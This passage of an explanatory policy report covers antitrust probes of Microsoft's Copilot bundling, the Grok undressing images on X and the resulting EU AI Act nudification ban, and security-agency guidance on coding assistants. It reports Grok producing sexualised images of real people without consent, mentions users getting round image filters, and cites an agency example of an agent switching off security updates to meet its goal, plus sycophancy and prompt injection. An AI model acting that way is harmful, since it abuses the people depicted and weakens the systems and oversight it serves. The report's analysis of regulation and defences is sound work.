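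Market power is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing many customers. The ACCC touched on it when it said the Office programs have few substitutes and people would not cancel them lightly. Leaving would be even harder for an organisation with thousands of employees, because its documents, email and login system may all depend on Microsoft. The two competition inquiries therefore deal mostly with business software.

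### The FTC's demands to Microsoft's rivals

The FTC, which can act against unfair methods of competition under Section 5, began investigating Microsoft near the end of the Biden administration. In late 2024 it ordered the company to hand over a large amount of information on its AI business and software licensing, some dating back to 2016. About a third of the questions concerned AI. They reflected the FTC's suspicion that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI projects after investing in OpenAI, which would have removed a potential competitor.

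In early 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the inquiry. The FTC asked whether Microsoft makes it harder to use Windows and Office on other companies' cloud services. It also asked how Microsoft bundles AI, security and identity software, which checks who is logging in and what they may open, into Windows and Office.

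The recipients compete with Microsoft, so they have useful knowledge but also a reason to complain. The FTC would have to check their claims against Microsoft's records and customers' experience. Microsoft and the FTC declined to comment to Bloomberg, and the FTC does not appear to have charged the company as of early December.

### Britain's investigation of business software

The CMA opened its investigation of Microsoft's business software on 14 May 2026, two months before its separate consumer case. It is deciding whether to give Microsoft "strategic market status", a legal designation that would let the CMA write rules for the company. According to the CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026), Microsoft qualifies only if it carries out a digital activity linked to the United Kingdom and has turnover above a set threshold. It must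 also have substantial and entrenched market power in that activity and a position of strategic significance, for instance because of its size or because many other businesses depend on it.

To judge whether Microsoft's market power is entrenched, the CMA has to look at least five years ahead, which is difficult with AI. A new assistant could give customers a reason to leave Office for the first time in decades, or it could tie them more closely to Microsoft if it works best with files and emails that Microsoft already stores.

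The authority estimates that more than 20 million people in Britain rely on Microsoft's software for work. It is examining the Office programs, Windows for personal computers, Windows for servers, database software and security software. The Office category includes the Copilot features in Word, Excel and Outlook, as well as the separate Microsoft 365 Copilot app. The investigation excludes sales to individual consumers, such as Family plan subscriptions.

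On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft. *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the CMA found the company in a strong position in every activity it had examined, and attributed this to barriers to switching. The CMA also planned to examine whether other AI providers have a "level playing field" against Copilot. The consultation closed on 13 November, and the deadline for a final decision is 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

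Designation would not mean that Microsoft had done anything wrong, or by itself change Copilot's price or packaging. Before imposing a conduct requirement, the CMA would have to consult on it and show that it was proportionate. It would not need to prove past harm, because it can impose requirements to prevent future harm. If Microsoft then broke a requirement, it could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

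Microsoft opposes the proposal, arguing that the scope is too broad and that commercial success is not evidence of entrenched power, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). The second point is partly right. A company can win most of a market by making a better product, which is why the CMA's evidence on switching matters. If customers stayed only because they liked Office, they could leave easily when something better appeared.

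### How a bundle can keep out a better tool

Bundling means selling several products as one package. Suppose an accountancy firm thinks Microsoft's assistant is worth £8 a month for each employee and a rival's is worth £12, because the rival's is better with spreadsheets. Microsoft charges £5 and the rival £6. If both companies sell their assistants separately, the firm would gain £3 per employee from Microsoft's and £6 from the rival's, so it buys the rival's.

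Now suppose Microsoft adds its assistant to the Office package, raises the package's price by £5 and stops selling a version without the assistant. The firm needs Office, so it pays the extra £5 whichever assistant it uses. The rival's assistant costs £6 but is worth only £4 more to the firm than Microsoft's, so the firm keeps Microsoft's, even though it would have preferred the rival's at the original prices. To win the sale, the rival would have to charge less than £4.

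Households can avoid this problem by choosing the Classic plan, if they know about it. An Australian who drops Copilot from the Personal plan saves A$50 a year, which can go towards another assistant. The European Commission used a similar remedy for Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and messages. In 2025 it accepted binding commitments from Microsoft to sell its office packages without Teams at a lower price and to make Teams work better with competing products. Microsoft has applied the commitments worldwide, but the CMA points out that nobody can enforce them in Britain.

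The accountancy example simplifies what businesses buy. Microsoft has sold the full business version of Copilot as an optional paid extra. The example fits Copilot Chat better, since many business licences include that simpler assistant for free. The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing (2026), an industry group critical of Microsoft, noted in a submission to the CMA that the company was also introducing business packages with Copilot built in and raising the prices of some packages from July 2026.

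The coalition's best example of harm comes from security software. One member said it loses 6% of its customers each year, all to Microsoft's bundle, and that the lost revenue reduces its research budget. A large customer reportedly admitted that the member's product was better but dropped it to save money. If this account is accurate, bundling can weaken a competitor's future products as well as its current sales. But the member is anonymous and competes with Microsoft, and a customer who chooses an adequate free tool over a better paid one may be spending sensibly.

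Another member raised the same concern about tools for making images and other visual material. It said bundling can make Microsoft's own tools seem "already included" or "good enough", so customers never try alternatives. Designer is an obvious candidate for this effect. An independent image generator would have to be much better before an office would approve and pay another supplier for the occasional picture in a presentation.

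A company can favour its own assistant in ways other than price. A rival's tool may lack access to the emails and calendars that Copilot can read, or may stop working properly after an Office update. Copilot's button may already be on the screen, while an employee may need five steps to install the alternative. The CMA is looking at all these practices. It has also noted that some AI features learn from use and become more valuable over time, so an early advantage from a default setting could grow.

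### The argument that customers benefit

Bundles are common because many customers like them. A small company gets one contract, one bill and one support line, often for less than the parts would cost separately. An assistant inside Outlook can find last month's invoice without anyone copying emails into another program. The CMA accepts that integration can improve security and performance, and that bundles can bring convenience and discounts.

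Microsoft says that "all our products, including Copilot, are open and interoperable", and that customers can use them alongside competing services at attractive prices. Bloomberg notes that a series of damaging hacks has also put pressure on the company to build stronger security into its main products. If a regulator made Microsoft sell that security software separately, some customers could be less safe.

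The argument about discounts is less convincing where adding Copilot raised the price, as it did for the home plans. A household that never uses the assistant pays A$40 more and gets no discount. The argument about integration is stronger, but it mainly supports offering customers an integrated assistant. It does not justify making a customer who prefers another assistant pay for both, or denying that assistant the same access to files when the customer agrees.

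American courts have considered Microsoft's bundling before. In the late 1990s the Justice Department accused the company of building Internet Explorer into Windows to defeat a rival browser, Netscape. An appeals court held in 2001 that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. On the separate claim that Microsoft had tied the browser to Windows, the court declined to treat the practice as automatically illegal, because combining software can improve it. The court required weighing the harm against the benefits, and the government then dropped that claim. If the FTC challenged the bundling of Copilot, it would probably have to do the same weighing.

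### Whether the inquiries reach GitHub Copilot

Neither competition inquiry clearly covers GitHub Copilot. The FTC reportedly asked about the bundling of software that Microsoft builds into products such as Windows and Office, but GitHub sells Copilot under a separate subscription. Bloomberg's account of the FTC's demands does not mention GitHub Copilot. However, the FTC has not published the demands, and its earlier questions about Microsoft's AI business were broad enough that some answers may have covered coding tools.

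In Britain, the CMA's description of the Office programs names Copilot features but not GitHub. The authority also said it would consider how far Microsoft's AI products, "such as those branded as Copilot", should fall within the investigation. GitHub Copilot carries that brand, so the investigation could cover it. Reports of the October proposal list the same five activities as before and do not mention the coding assistant.

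The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing asked the CMA to include GitHub explicitly. It argued that programmers use GitHub to create, record and manage information together, which is how the CMA defines the purpose of an office package. It also said that Microsoft's sales staff offer GitHub free or at a large discount in wider negotiations with business customers. By that account, GitHub is part of a bundle even if it does not appear in the Office menu. However, applying the CMA's definition to GitHub is a stretch. Few people would consider a tool for storing and reviewing code similar to Word, and a definition that loose could cover almost any software used at work.

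The coalition has a more specific complaint about Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's free program for writing code. Other companies can make coding assistants that run inside it, but Microsoft does not let them publish extensions that use certain experimental connections to the program. The coalition says GitHub Copilot's chat tool uses those connections. The coalition wants Microsoft to give rivals the same access at the same time, to document it, and to stop favouring GitHub Copilot in search rankings and default settings.

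How much this matters depends partly on how many programmers use Visual Studio Code, and estimates differ widely. The coalition puts the editor's share above 70%. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026), which also criticised Microsoft in its submission, cited a CMA finding of 30–40% for 2023. The two figures may measure different things, since a programmer can use several editors and count as a user of each. Microsoft also publishes most of the program's source code under an open-source licence, so a competitor can build its own version with whatever connections it likes, as the company behind the coding assistant Cursor did. But such a version cannot freely use Microsoft's online extension store, one of the main attractions of the original.

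## Sexual images made with Grok and the rules that followed

In January 2026, users of the social network X could ask xAI's chatbot Grok to undress a person in a photograph, and Grok posted the result publicly. Most of the people harmed were not Grok's customers. Shane Jones had warned American officials about similar abuse of DALL-E 3 two years earlier. Authorities in Europe, America and Asia responded to the Grok images within weeks, and the EU later added a ban on nudification (using AI to make a sexual or nude image of a real person without consent) to its AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, while the main European investigations were still open.

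### What Grok did on X

X users could reply to someone's photograph and tag Grok's account with an instruction, and Grok would post an altered version in the same conversation. In late December 2025, X also added an editing button to pictures. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, users used Grok to make photo-realistic pictures of women and children with their clothes removed. Nudification websites had offered this for years, but Grok was free at first and posted the new picture directly under the original, where the person's friends and colleagues might see it.

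On 22 January, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, published the most widely quoted estimate of the scale, three million sexualised images in a matter of days (LexisNexis, 2026). The Center took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million pictures that Grok had posted over eleven days, found that about 65% met its definition of sexualised, and applied that share to the total. The definition included people in underwear or swimwear. *The New York Times* made a lower estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, or 200,000 a day. Neither estimate measures how many of the pictures were of real people who had not consented.

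The Center's estimate for children, about 23,000 images, is less precise. It implies that the sample contained only about 100 such images, so from sampling error alone the true number could be anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes them as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The sample cannot support that claim, because a picture of a child in swimwear might meet the Center's definition but not the legal one. Even a small fraction of 23,000 images of abuse material would have been a serious failure.

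On 9 January X limited image-making through the Grok account to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this made creating unlawful images a premium service. Under what CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* calls mounting pressure, X then said it had stopped users from editing pictures of real people in this way. The new limits applied to subscribers too.

These changes seem to have worked better on Grok's public account than in its private chatbot. Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and their colleagues, fully clothed, to the chatbot, often telling it that the person pictured had not consented. In February, Reuters reported that Grok had produced sexualised pictures in response to 45 of 55 requests.

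### Ofcom's case and the gap around chatbots

Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act 2023 on 12 January. Ofcom (2026) said it would examine whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content before making significant changes to its service, taken steps to keep people from seeing intimate images shared without consent, and removed such images quickly. It would also examine how X protected children from pornography.

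The Act mainly covers services where users share material with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Suppose a man replies to a neighbour's holiday photograph on X and asks Grok to undress her. Other users can see the resulting post, so X must reduce the risk of such posts and take them down. If he makes the same request in the standalone Grok app and keeps the picture to himself, no other user sees it. If the picture is pornographic, the app must check users' ages to keep children out, but this does not protect the neighbour.

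This is why Ofcom (2026) said on 3 February that it could not investigate standalone Grok for creating illegal images. It was still considering a case against xAI over age checks. The man in the example may have committed a crime, because since 6 February it has been illegal in Britain to create such an image or ask for one. But Ofcom supervises companies and does not prosecute individuals.

Ofcom had run into the same limit with smaller companies. By January it had fined a nudification site for lacking robust age checks, but it could not punish the site for creating fake nude images of adults.

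In February and March, Ofcom audited X and Grok from its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. On 14 October it narrowed the case and stopped pursuing the duties specific to children for now, without deciding whether X had broken them. It had found that accounts could still view some pornography on X without proving the user's age, and X fixed this when told. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) states that the fault had no direct connection with the reports about Grok.

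The rest of the case covers illegal content, including the sexual images that prompted it, and how X handles complaints. If Ofcom finds enough evidence, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before deciding. It could then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For the most serious continuing breaches, Ofcom can ask a court to block a site in Britain. Ofcom promised another update before the end of 2026.

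### The European Commission's case against X

The Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The investigation covers X's deployment of Grok in the EU, and the Commission also widened an older inquiry into how X recommends posts, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, identifies the legal basis as Articles 34 and 35, which require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

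The Commission has not made a finding, but it said the risks "seem to have materialised" (Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*, 2026). It is also asking whether X submitted a special risk assessment before adding Grok features that could greatly change the platform's risks (ICTbusiness' *EC Launches Probe Into X Over Grok Issues*).

X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X might argue that it did not have to assess Grok because another company, xAI, makes it. Vergnolle replies that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. Her argument seems hard to answer for the Grok account that posts pictures in conversations on X.

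The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA, but it had not decided the Grok case by 3 December. Any fine would probably meet resistance. X is already asking an EU court to annul a separate €120 million fine, imposed in late 2025 over its blue check marks and other matters. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in that case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

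### Data protection, American states and the blocks

Data-protection law applies when a company processes information about an identifiable person, including a photograph, whether or not anyone shares the result. It can therefore cover pictures made privately in the standalone Grok app, which Ofcom cannot investigate. On 3 February, Britain's Information Commissioner began investigating how X and xAI developed and deployed Grok, whether they used personal data lawfully, and whether they had safeguards against harmful images. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for the EU, opened a similar inquiry two weeks later.

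In the United States, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January and sent the company a letter two days later demanding that it stop producing the images. Bonta cited state laws on sexual deepfakes and unfair business practices. A group of state attorneys general also wrote to xAI that month. Such letters can precede a lawsuit but, unlike court orders, aren't binding.

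Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines later that week. All three restored access by 1 February, after receiving assurances about safeguards. Blocking worked faster than any European procedure because these governments could act before proving a breach. It also cut off people using Grok for ordinary purposes, which is one reason British law requires a court to approve a block.

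| Authority | Legal basis | What it concerns | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | Illegal content and complaints on X | Open, no provisional finding |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | X's assessment and reduction of risks from Grok | Open, no decision |
| British Information Commissioner | Data-protection law | Personal data and safeguards at X and xAI | No decision apparent |
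| Irish Data Protection Commission | EU data-protection law | X's processing of Europeans' data through Grok | No decision apparent |
| California attorney general | State laws on sexual deepfakes and unfair business practices | Images made with xAI's tool | Demand to stop in January; no court ruling apparent |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | National rules on illegal online content | Public access to Grok | Access restored by 1 February |

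### What the EU ban covers

The European Commission's original proposal, in November 2025, was to simplify the AI Act. Members of the European Parliament pushed for a ban on nudification tools, according to Koever's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026). Negotiators agreed on the package on 7 May 2026 (European Commission, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026). Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*).

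The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists forbidden practices. One concerns intimate images of identifiable people and applies only if every element in the table is present.

| Element | Inside the ban | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic material | Credible pictures, video or audio, even in an unlikely setting | Cartoonish or physically impossible bodies |
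| Identifiable person | A real person whom others could recognise | An invented person |
| Intimate content | Genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks or female breasts; sexually explicit activity | Partial nudity that reveals none of these |
| No consent | The person has not explicitly agreed to this use | A picture the person has freely and explicitly agreed to |
| Greater exposure | A clothed person becomes nude, or the sexual activity changes | A new background or better contrast in an existing nude picture |

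The third row leaves out much of what happened on X. Many of Grok's pictures put women in bikinis or underwear, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted those among its three million. The ban does not apply to such a picture, however humiliating, if it exposes none of the listed parts and shows no sexual activity. Legislators had a reason to draw the line there, since a wider rule could catch swimwear shops that let customers try on clothes virtually. But the regulation could have used consent to tell the cases apart, because those customers choose to try on the clothes.

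The other prohibition covers child sexual abuse material, even if it is wholly synthetic and regardless of consent. It has narrow exceptions, including for police work and authorised tests of a system's safeguards.

Both prohibitions cover providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, and deployers, who use them. A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to make the forbidden material. It also breaks the rule if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without significant technical changes. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system in order to make such material, so generating it by accident is not a violation.

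The AI Act's ban is aimed mainly at companies. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a teenager who uses an app at home to make a nude image of a classmate seems to fall outside the ban on use, although criminal law may apply.

### An ordinary photo editor

Suppose a small company in Lisbon sells a photo editor for holiday pictures. Customers mark part of a photo and describe what should replace it, and an image model fills in the area. The company advertises the editor for removing strangers from beaches and changing the colour of a jacket. One customer uploads a photo of a colleague, marks her dress and asks the editor to remove it.

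The editor's intended purpose is innocent, so the question is whether a nude result is foreseeable and reproducible. Anyone selling a tool that can replace clothing should foresee requests for nudes, particularly after January 2026. If most attempts produce a realistic nude, the result is reproducible. If the customer could get one only by downloading the model and retraining it, that would probably count as a significant technical modification, and the company would have a good defence.

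The company then needs to show that its safeguards are adequate. Regulation 2026/1744 mentions cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, checking requests and finished pictures, and detecting abuse. A company need not use all of them. If the Lisbon editor only blocks a few explicit words, and slightly different wording gets past the block, the company will struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate. It has a much stronger case if it also checks each finished picture before showing it and fixes failures that users report.

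The rules do not make clear how reliable the checks must be. The binding article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the explanatory text also accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Neither sets a pass rate. In OpenAI's own tests, its checks let through about 1% of deliberately difficult prompts, so a user who keeps trying may eventually succeed. Koever notes that people can also get round the safeguards at OpenAI and Google. A company that kept its filters up to date and responded to reports would have a strong case that it had complied, even if users occasionally got past the filters.

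The maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. If the Lisbon company has a turnover of €2 million, its fine could not exceed €140,000. An authority could also order it to withdraw the editor, which might hurt it more than the fine.

Tools built on open models, which anyone can download and alter, are harder to control. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, warned that making the developers of open models liable for every misuse would hold back research and strengthen the largest companies. According to Koever, the new rules address this by making anyone who removes an open model's safeguards responsible for the altered version. This is fair to the original developer, but authorities have to find the person who altered the model, who may be anonymous and outside the EU.

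### Who enforces the ban

The Commission supervises AI systems that are part of a very large platform, so it is responsible for Grok on X. Its AI Office also supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, which should include the standalone Grok app. National authorities supervise most other tools, including the Lisbon photo editor if it uses another company's model. The ban does not apply retroactively to January, but it applies to what Grok can do now.

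National preparations for enforcement are uneven. Germany's network regulator has received more than forty new posts for its work on the AI Act, Koever reported. But 81 members of the European Parliament complained in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). Earlier in the year, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not fully settled how national authorities would share the work with the AI Office (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*).

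On the first morning of the EU ban, people in Germany and Italy could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, put their EU traffic at 6.3 million visits in October. To avoid harming anyone, the investigators tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a nonexistent person. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free.

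The test did not itself show a breach, because the ban protects only identifiable people. Sites could in theory check the faces of real people more carefully, but most seemed to rely on tick-boxes and warnings asking users to confirm that they had consent, which users can do falsely. Under the regulation, tools intended to make nude pictures should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. Mantzarlis suggested that regulators either get full access to how the sites process photographs or set up a legal way to test them with pictures donated for the purpose.

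The Commission began with the companies that lead users to these tools. On 2 December it sent requests for information under the DSA to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission also published draft guidelines on the ban and will accept comments until 8 January 2027. The sites also rely on large companies such as Cloudflare, which provides internet infrastructure, so an authority that cannot find a site's owner may get further by approaching its suppliers.

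### Marks and labels on AI-made pictures

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a way software can detect, such as with a hidden pattern in the pixels or information stored in the file. A deployer that publishes a deepfake (a realistic fake of a real person, place or event) must tell people it is artificial. Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published the next day.

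Providers whose systems were already on sale had until 2 December to add marks, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If the Lisbon company launched its editor in 2025, it could wait until then, but a competitor launching in September had to include a mark from the start. Tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the picture are exempt. Adjusting the brightness would not need a mark, but replacing a dress probably would.

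A mark can help a platform find and label AI-made pictures, and may help a victim prove that an image is fake. It does much less to reduce the harm, because a nude picture of a colleague is still humiliating even if everyone knows that a machine made it. People who want to deceive others will also look for ways to remove the mark. A platform cannot use the mark alone to decide which pictures to delete, because it does not show whether the person pictured consented.

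### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, including a realistic fake. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. According to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), British law now sets a 48-hour deadline too, but the EU has no fixed deadline.

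The FTC enforces the removal duty. The Act treats a failure to comply as a breach of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, so a platform can face civil penalties without first violating an order. This gives the FTC much clearer grounds for action than it had with Copilot Designer. In April 2026, federal prosecutors in Ohio reported the first conviction under the criminal part of the Act. No FTC case against a platform is known yet.

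Like the EU ban, the Act does not cover most bikini pictures, because it applies only to images showing nudity or sexual conduct. It also does not prohibit selling a nudification tool. If a man makes a nude picture of his neighbour and never publishes it, she has no platform to send a request to and may not know the picture exists. EFF objects that platforms with only two days to judge a request may delete lawful pictures to be safe.

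### Whether Europe needed another law

Vergnolle asks whether the EU should have enforced the DSA more vigorously instead of adding a prohibition. X already had to assess the dangers of its service, and child sexual abuse material was already illegal. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. If a regulator had insisted on a proper assessment before X deployed Grok, it might have prevented much of the harm. The Commission had not decided the case more than ten months after opening it, and it will also enforce the new ban against Grok.

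Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs who led work on the amendments, told Euronews (2026) that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty until now". EU law mostly treated nudification as a content, privacy or transparency issue, and no law specifically prohibited it. The ban makes the authority's task more direct. An inspector can test what the Lisbon photo editor produces and ask what the company did to prevent nudification, while the Commission has to examine how a huge platform judged and managed its risks to bring the DSA case against X.

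The case for a new law is strongest for small sites. The DSA's strictest duties cover only the largest platforms and search engines, and requiring X to assess its risks better does little about pages on small sites. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. That count is uncertain because it includes old search results whose content may never have existed. They found manipulated images still online for eight members, all women. For 22, they found pages that put a biography or portrait next to links to AI tools.

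Vergnolle's argument is therefore persuasive about X but less so about the rest of the market. Enforcement alone is also sometimes not enough, as in Britain, where Ofcom could not have used its existing powers against private image-making in standalone Grok. Existing data protection law does have one advantage over the new ban, because it does not depend on how much of a body a picture reveals. If the Irish or British authority decides that Grok had no lawful basis for putting a stranger in a bikini, that decision would protect many of the people the ban leaves out.

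## Security and data reviews of coding assistants

Public bodies worry mainly that coding assistants write insecure code and that private code leaves an organisation when its staff use them. Most of the reviews have come from security agencies, which influence vendors through their customers rather than through fines. A bank or ministry that follows an agency's advice may refuse to buy a tool or insist on stricter terms.

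### The French and German report

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, and its German counterpart, BSI, jointly published *AI Coding Assistants* in October 2024. It sets out the tools' main risks and what organisations can do about them. The agencies did not recommend a ban, and ANSSI (2024) expected the tools to become an indispensable part of software development.

| Risk | What can go wrong | Main advice |
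|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidentiality | Code, passwords or keys reach the provider and perhaps its training data | Use company accounts with clear contract terms; keep secrets out of prompts |
| Automation bias | Programmers trust a suggestion because it looks convincing | Train staff; discuss generated code openly |
| Poor or insecure code | The program fails or contains a security flaw | Review all generated code; run automatic tests and scanners |
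| Invented packages | The assistant recommends software that does not exist, which attackers can exploit | Check unfamiliar packages; keep a list of approved ones |
| Prompt injection | The assistant obeys hostile instructions in material it reads | Ask the provider about its protections; limit what the assistant can read |
| Poisoning | Someone tampers with the training data or the model | Providers should vet their data; customers should record which tools they use |
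| Extensions | An add-on acts on internal systems in unexpected ways | Limit and audit extensions |

The first risk is that programmers may give secrets to the assistant's provider, even with no attacker involved. Suppose Ben, the programmer with the stock-warning program, pastes a whole file into an assistant to find a mistake, and the file includes the secret key to a supplier's system. The provider now has the key, and how it may use the key depends largely on the contract. ANSSI and BSI therefore want companies to forbid private accounts for business work. They also want managers to offer an approved tool, because staff without one may use their own without telling anyone.

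In the research that the agencies cited, 16 models wrote 576,000 code samples containing 2.23 million references to packages, which are ready-made pieces of software that a program can use. Of those references, 19.7% were to packages that did not exist, though the rate varied greatly between models. Developers have since replaced many of those models, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones, but checking that a package is genuine takes little time.

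ANSSI and BSI's advice on staffing is more expensive to follow. They warned that if programmers produce more code, the teams that check it need more people or better tools. If a company's code output doubles while the same two people review it, they have half as much time for each line. Any estimate of what an assistant saves should include the cost of the extra reviewers or tools.

### Newer guidance on agents and vibe coding

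Many coding assistants now work as agents that can open files, run programs and carry out several steps without waiting for approval. A mistake can therefore do damage before anyone reads the code. On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published joint advice on AI agents in general. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access.

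In one of the agencies' examples, an agent is told to keep a system running as much as possible. It might turn off security updates because installing them requires a restart, which would meet its stated goal but make the system less safe. Limiting its permissions would help, since an agent without access to the update settings could not turn updates off, even with poorly written instructions.

Applied strictly, the advice would keep coding agents away from payment systems, medical records and much other important software. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which co-wrote it, took a more flexible approach five months later in guidance on vibe coding, the practice of describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it. *Managing security risks in vibe coding (ITSM.60.043)* (2026) advises organisations to increase review, testing and approval as the risk rises. A prototype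 that uses no sensitive data needs less checking than a login system that handles passwords, but the user remains responsible for both.

The Canadian agency also warned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with the user. A programmer who asks "This login page is secure, isn't it?" may get a reassuring answer. The agency recommends asking neutral questions and says users should not treat the tool's agreement as proof that code is secure.

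Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) shares many of these concerns but has been more hopeful. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, told a conference in San Francisco on 24 March 2026 that most software was already insecure and that AI tools could improve it if developers designed them well. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* reported that Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, wrote the same day that AI-generated code posed "intolerable risks" for many organisations.

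Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* summarises Chismon's proposals, which include using AI to review code written by people as well as by machines. He also wants fixed rules that limit what a program can do even if its code is bad. For example, an organisation could let Ben's stock program contact only the supplier's website and use AI to keep the list of permitted addresses up to date. A flaw would then do less harm. The NCSC admitted that nobody yet knows exactly what would make vibe coding safe, according to The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks*.

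### Measurements of flaws in AI-written code

In 2021, researchers found security flaws in about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot wrote for tasks where security mistakes were likely. ANSSI and BSI cited that study, but two later measurements give very different figures.

The higher figure comes from Veracode, a company that sells security-testing tools. It gave security-sensitive coding tasks to more than 100 language models and checked the results for weaknesses on the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of serious risks in web applications. It found at least one such weakness in 45% of the samples, and the rate did not improve between 2025 and early 2026, according to the Malta Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Veracode benefits when customers worry about insecure code, though that does not make its tests wrong.

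In a study presented in late 2025, Maximilian Schreiber and Pascal Tippe scanned 7,703 files from public GitHub repositories with software that looks for known types of weakness. They chose files whose programmers had credited an AI tool, usually ChatGPT. According to eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large databases for borders and policing, they found 4,241 weaknesses of 77 types, but 87.9% of the AI-generated code had none that the scanner could identify. Python code had more flaws than JavaScript or TypeScript.

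The two results are compatible. Every Veracode task gave the model a chance to make a security mistake, while a file that arranges buttons on a page may offer very few. People also chose which files to publish on GitHub and may have corrected them first. But scanners miss some flaws, so the remaining 87.9% may not all be secure. Neither study compared the models with people doing the same work.

Neither figure measures how many flaws survive a competent review. Veracode tested output before any programmer had worked on it, and the GitHub study could not tell which files had been carefully reviewed. In a British government trial, programmers used only 15% of AI-generated code without editing it, according to a software supplier's comment in IT Brief UK. That is mildly reassuring, but a programmer may edit code, for example by renaming a variable, without checking it for security flaws.

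Some evidence suggests that people review AI-written code too lightly. In a 2023 experiment that eu-LISA describes, people with an assistant were more likely to write insecure solutions than people without one, and many trusted the tool's output. Asking the tool to keep improving its own work may not help, since vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds of changes in another experiment. Newer models might do better in both tests, and eu-LISA accepts that concerns about the security of AI-written code could become irrelevant fairly soon.

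Counting flaws in released software would be more useful but is difficult. Researchers at Georgia Tech traced 35 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to AI-written code in March 2026, according to *The VibeSec Reckoning*. That is a tiny share of the thousands catalogued each month, but it includes only the cases the researchers could trace, and programs rarely record which lines an assistant wrote.

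The number of defects also depends on how much code is written. ITPro reported that NCSC research found defects per line have stayed roughly the same, while the amount of source code in systems doubles about every 42 months. At that rate, a system would have four times as many defects after seven years. If assistants write code no worse than people do but help them write much more of it, the total number of defects will still rise unless testing improves.

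### GitHub's use of interaction data

The programmers who sued over Copilot objected to training on public repositories. On 25 March 2026 GitHub announced that it would also train its models on what people type into Copilot and what they do with the answers. Since 24 April this has applied to individual users on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out.

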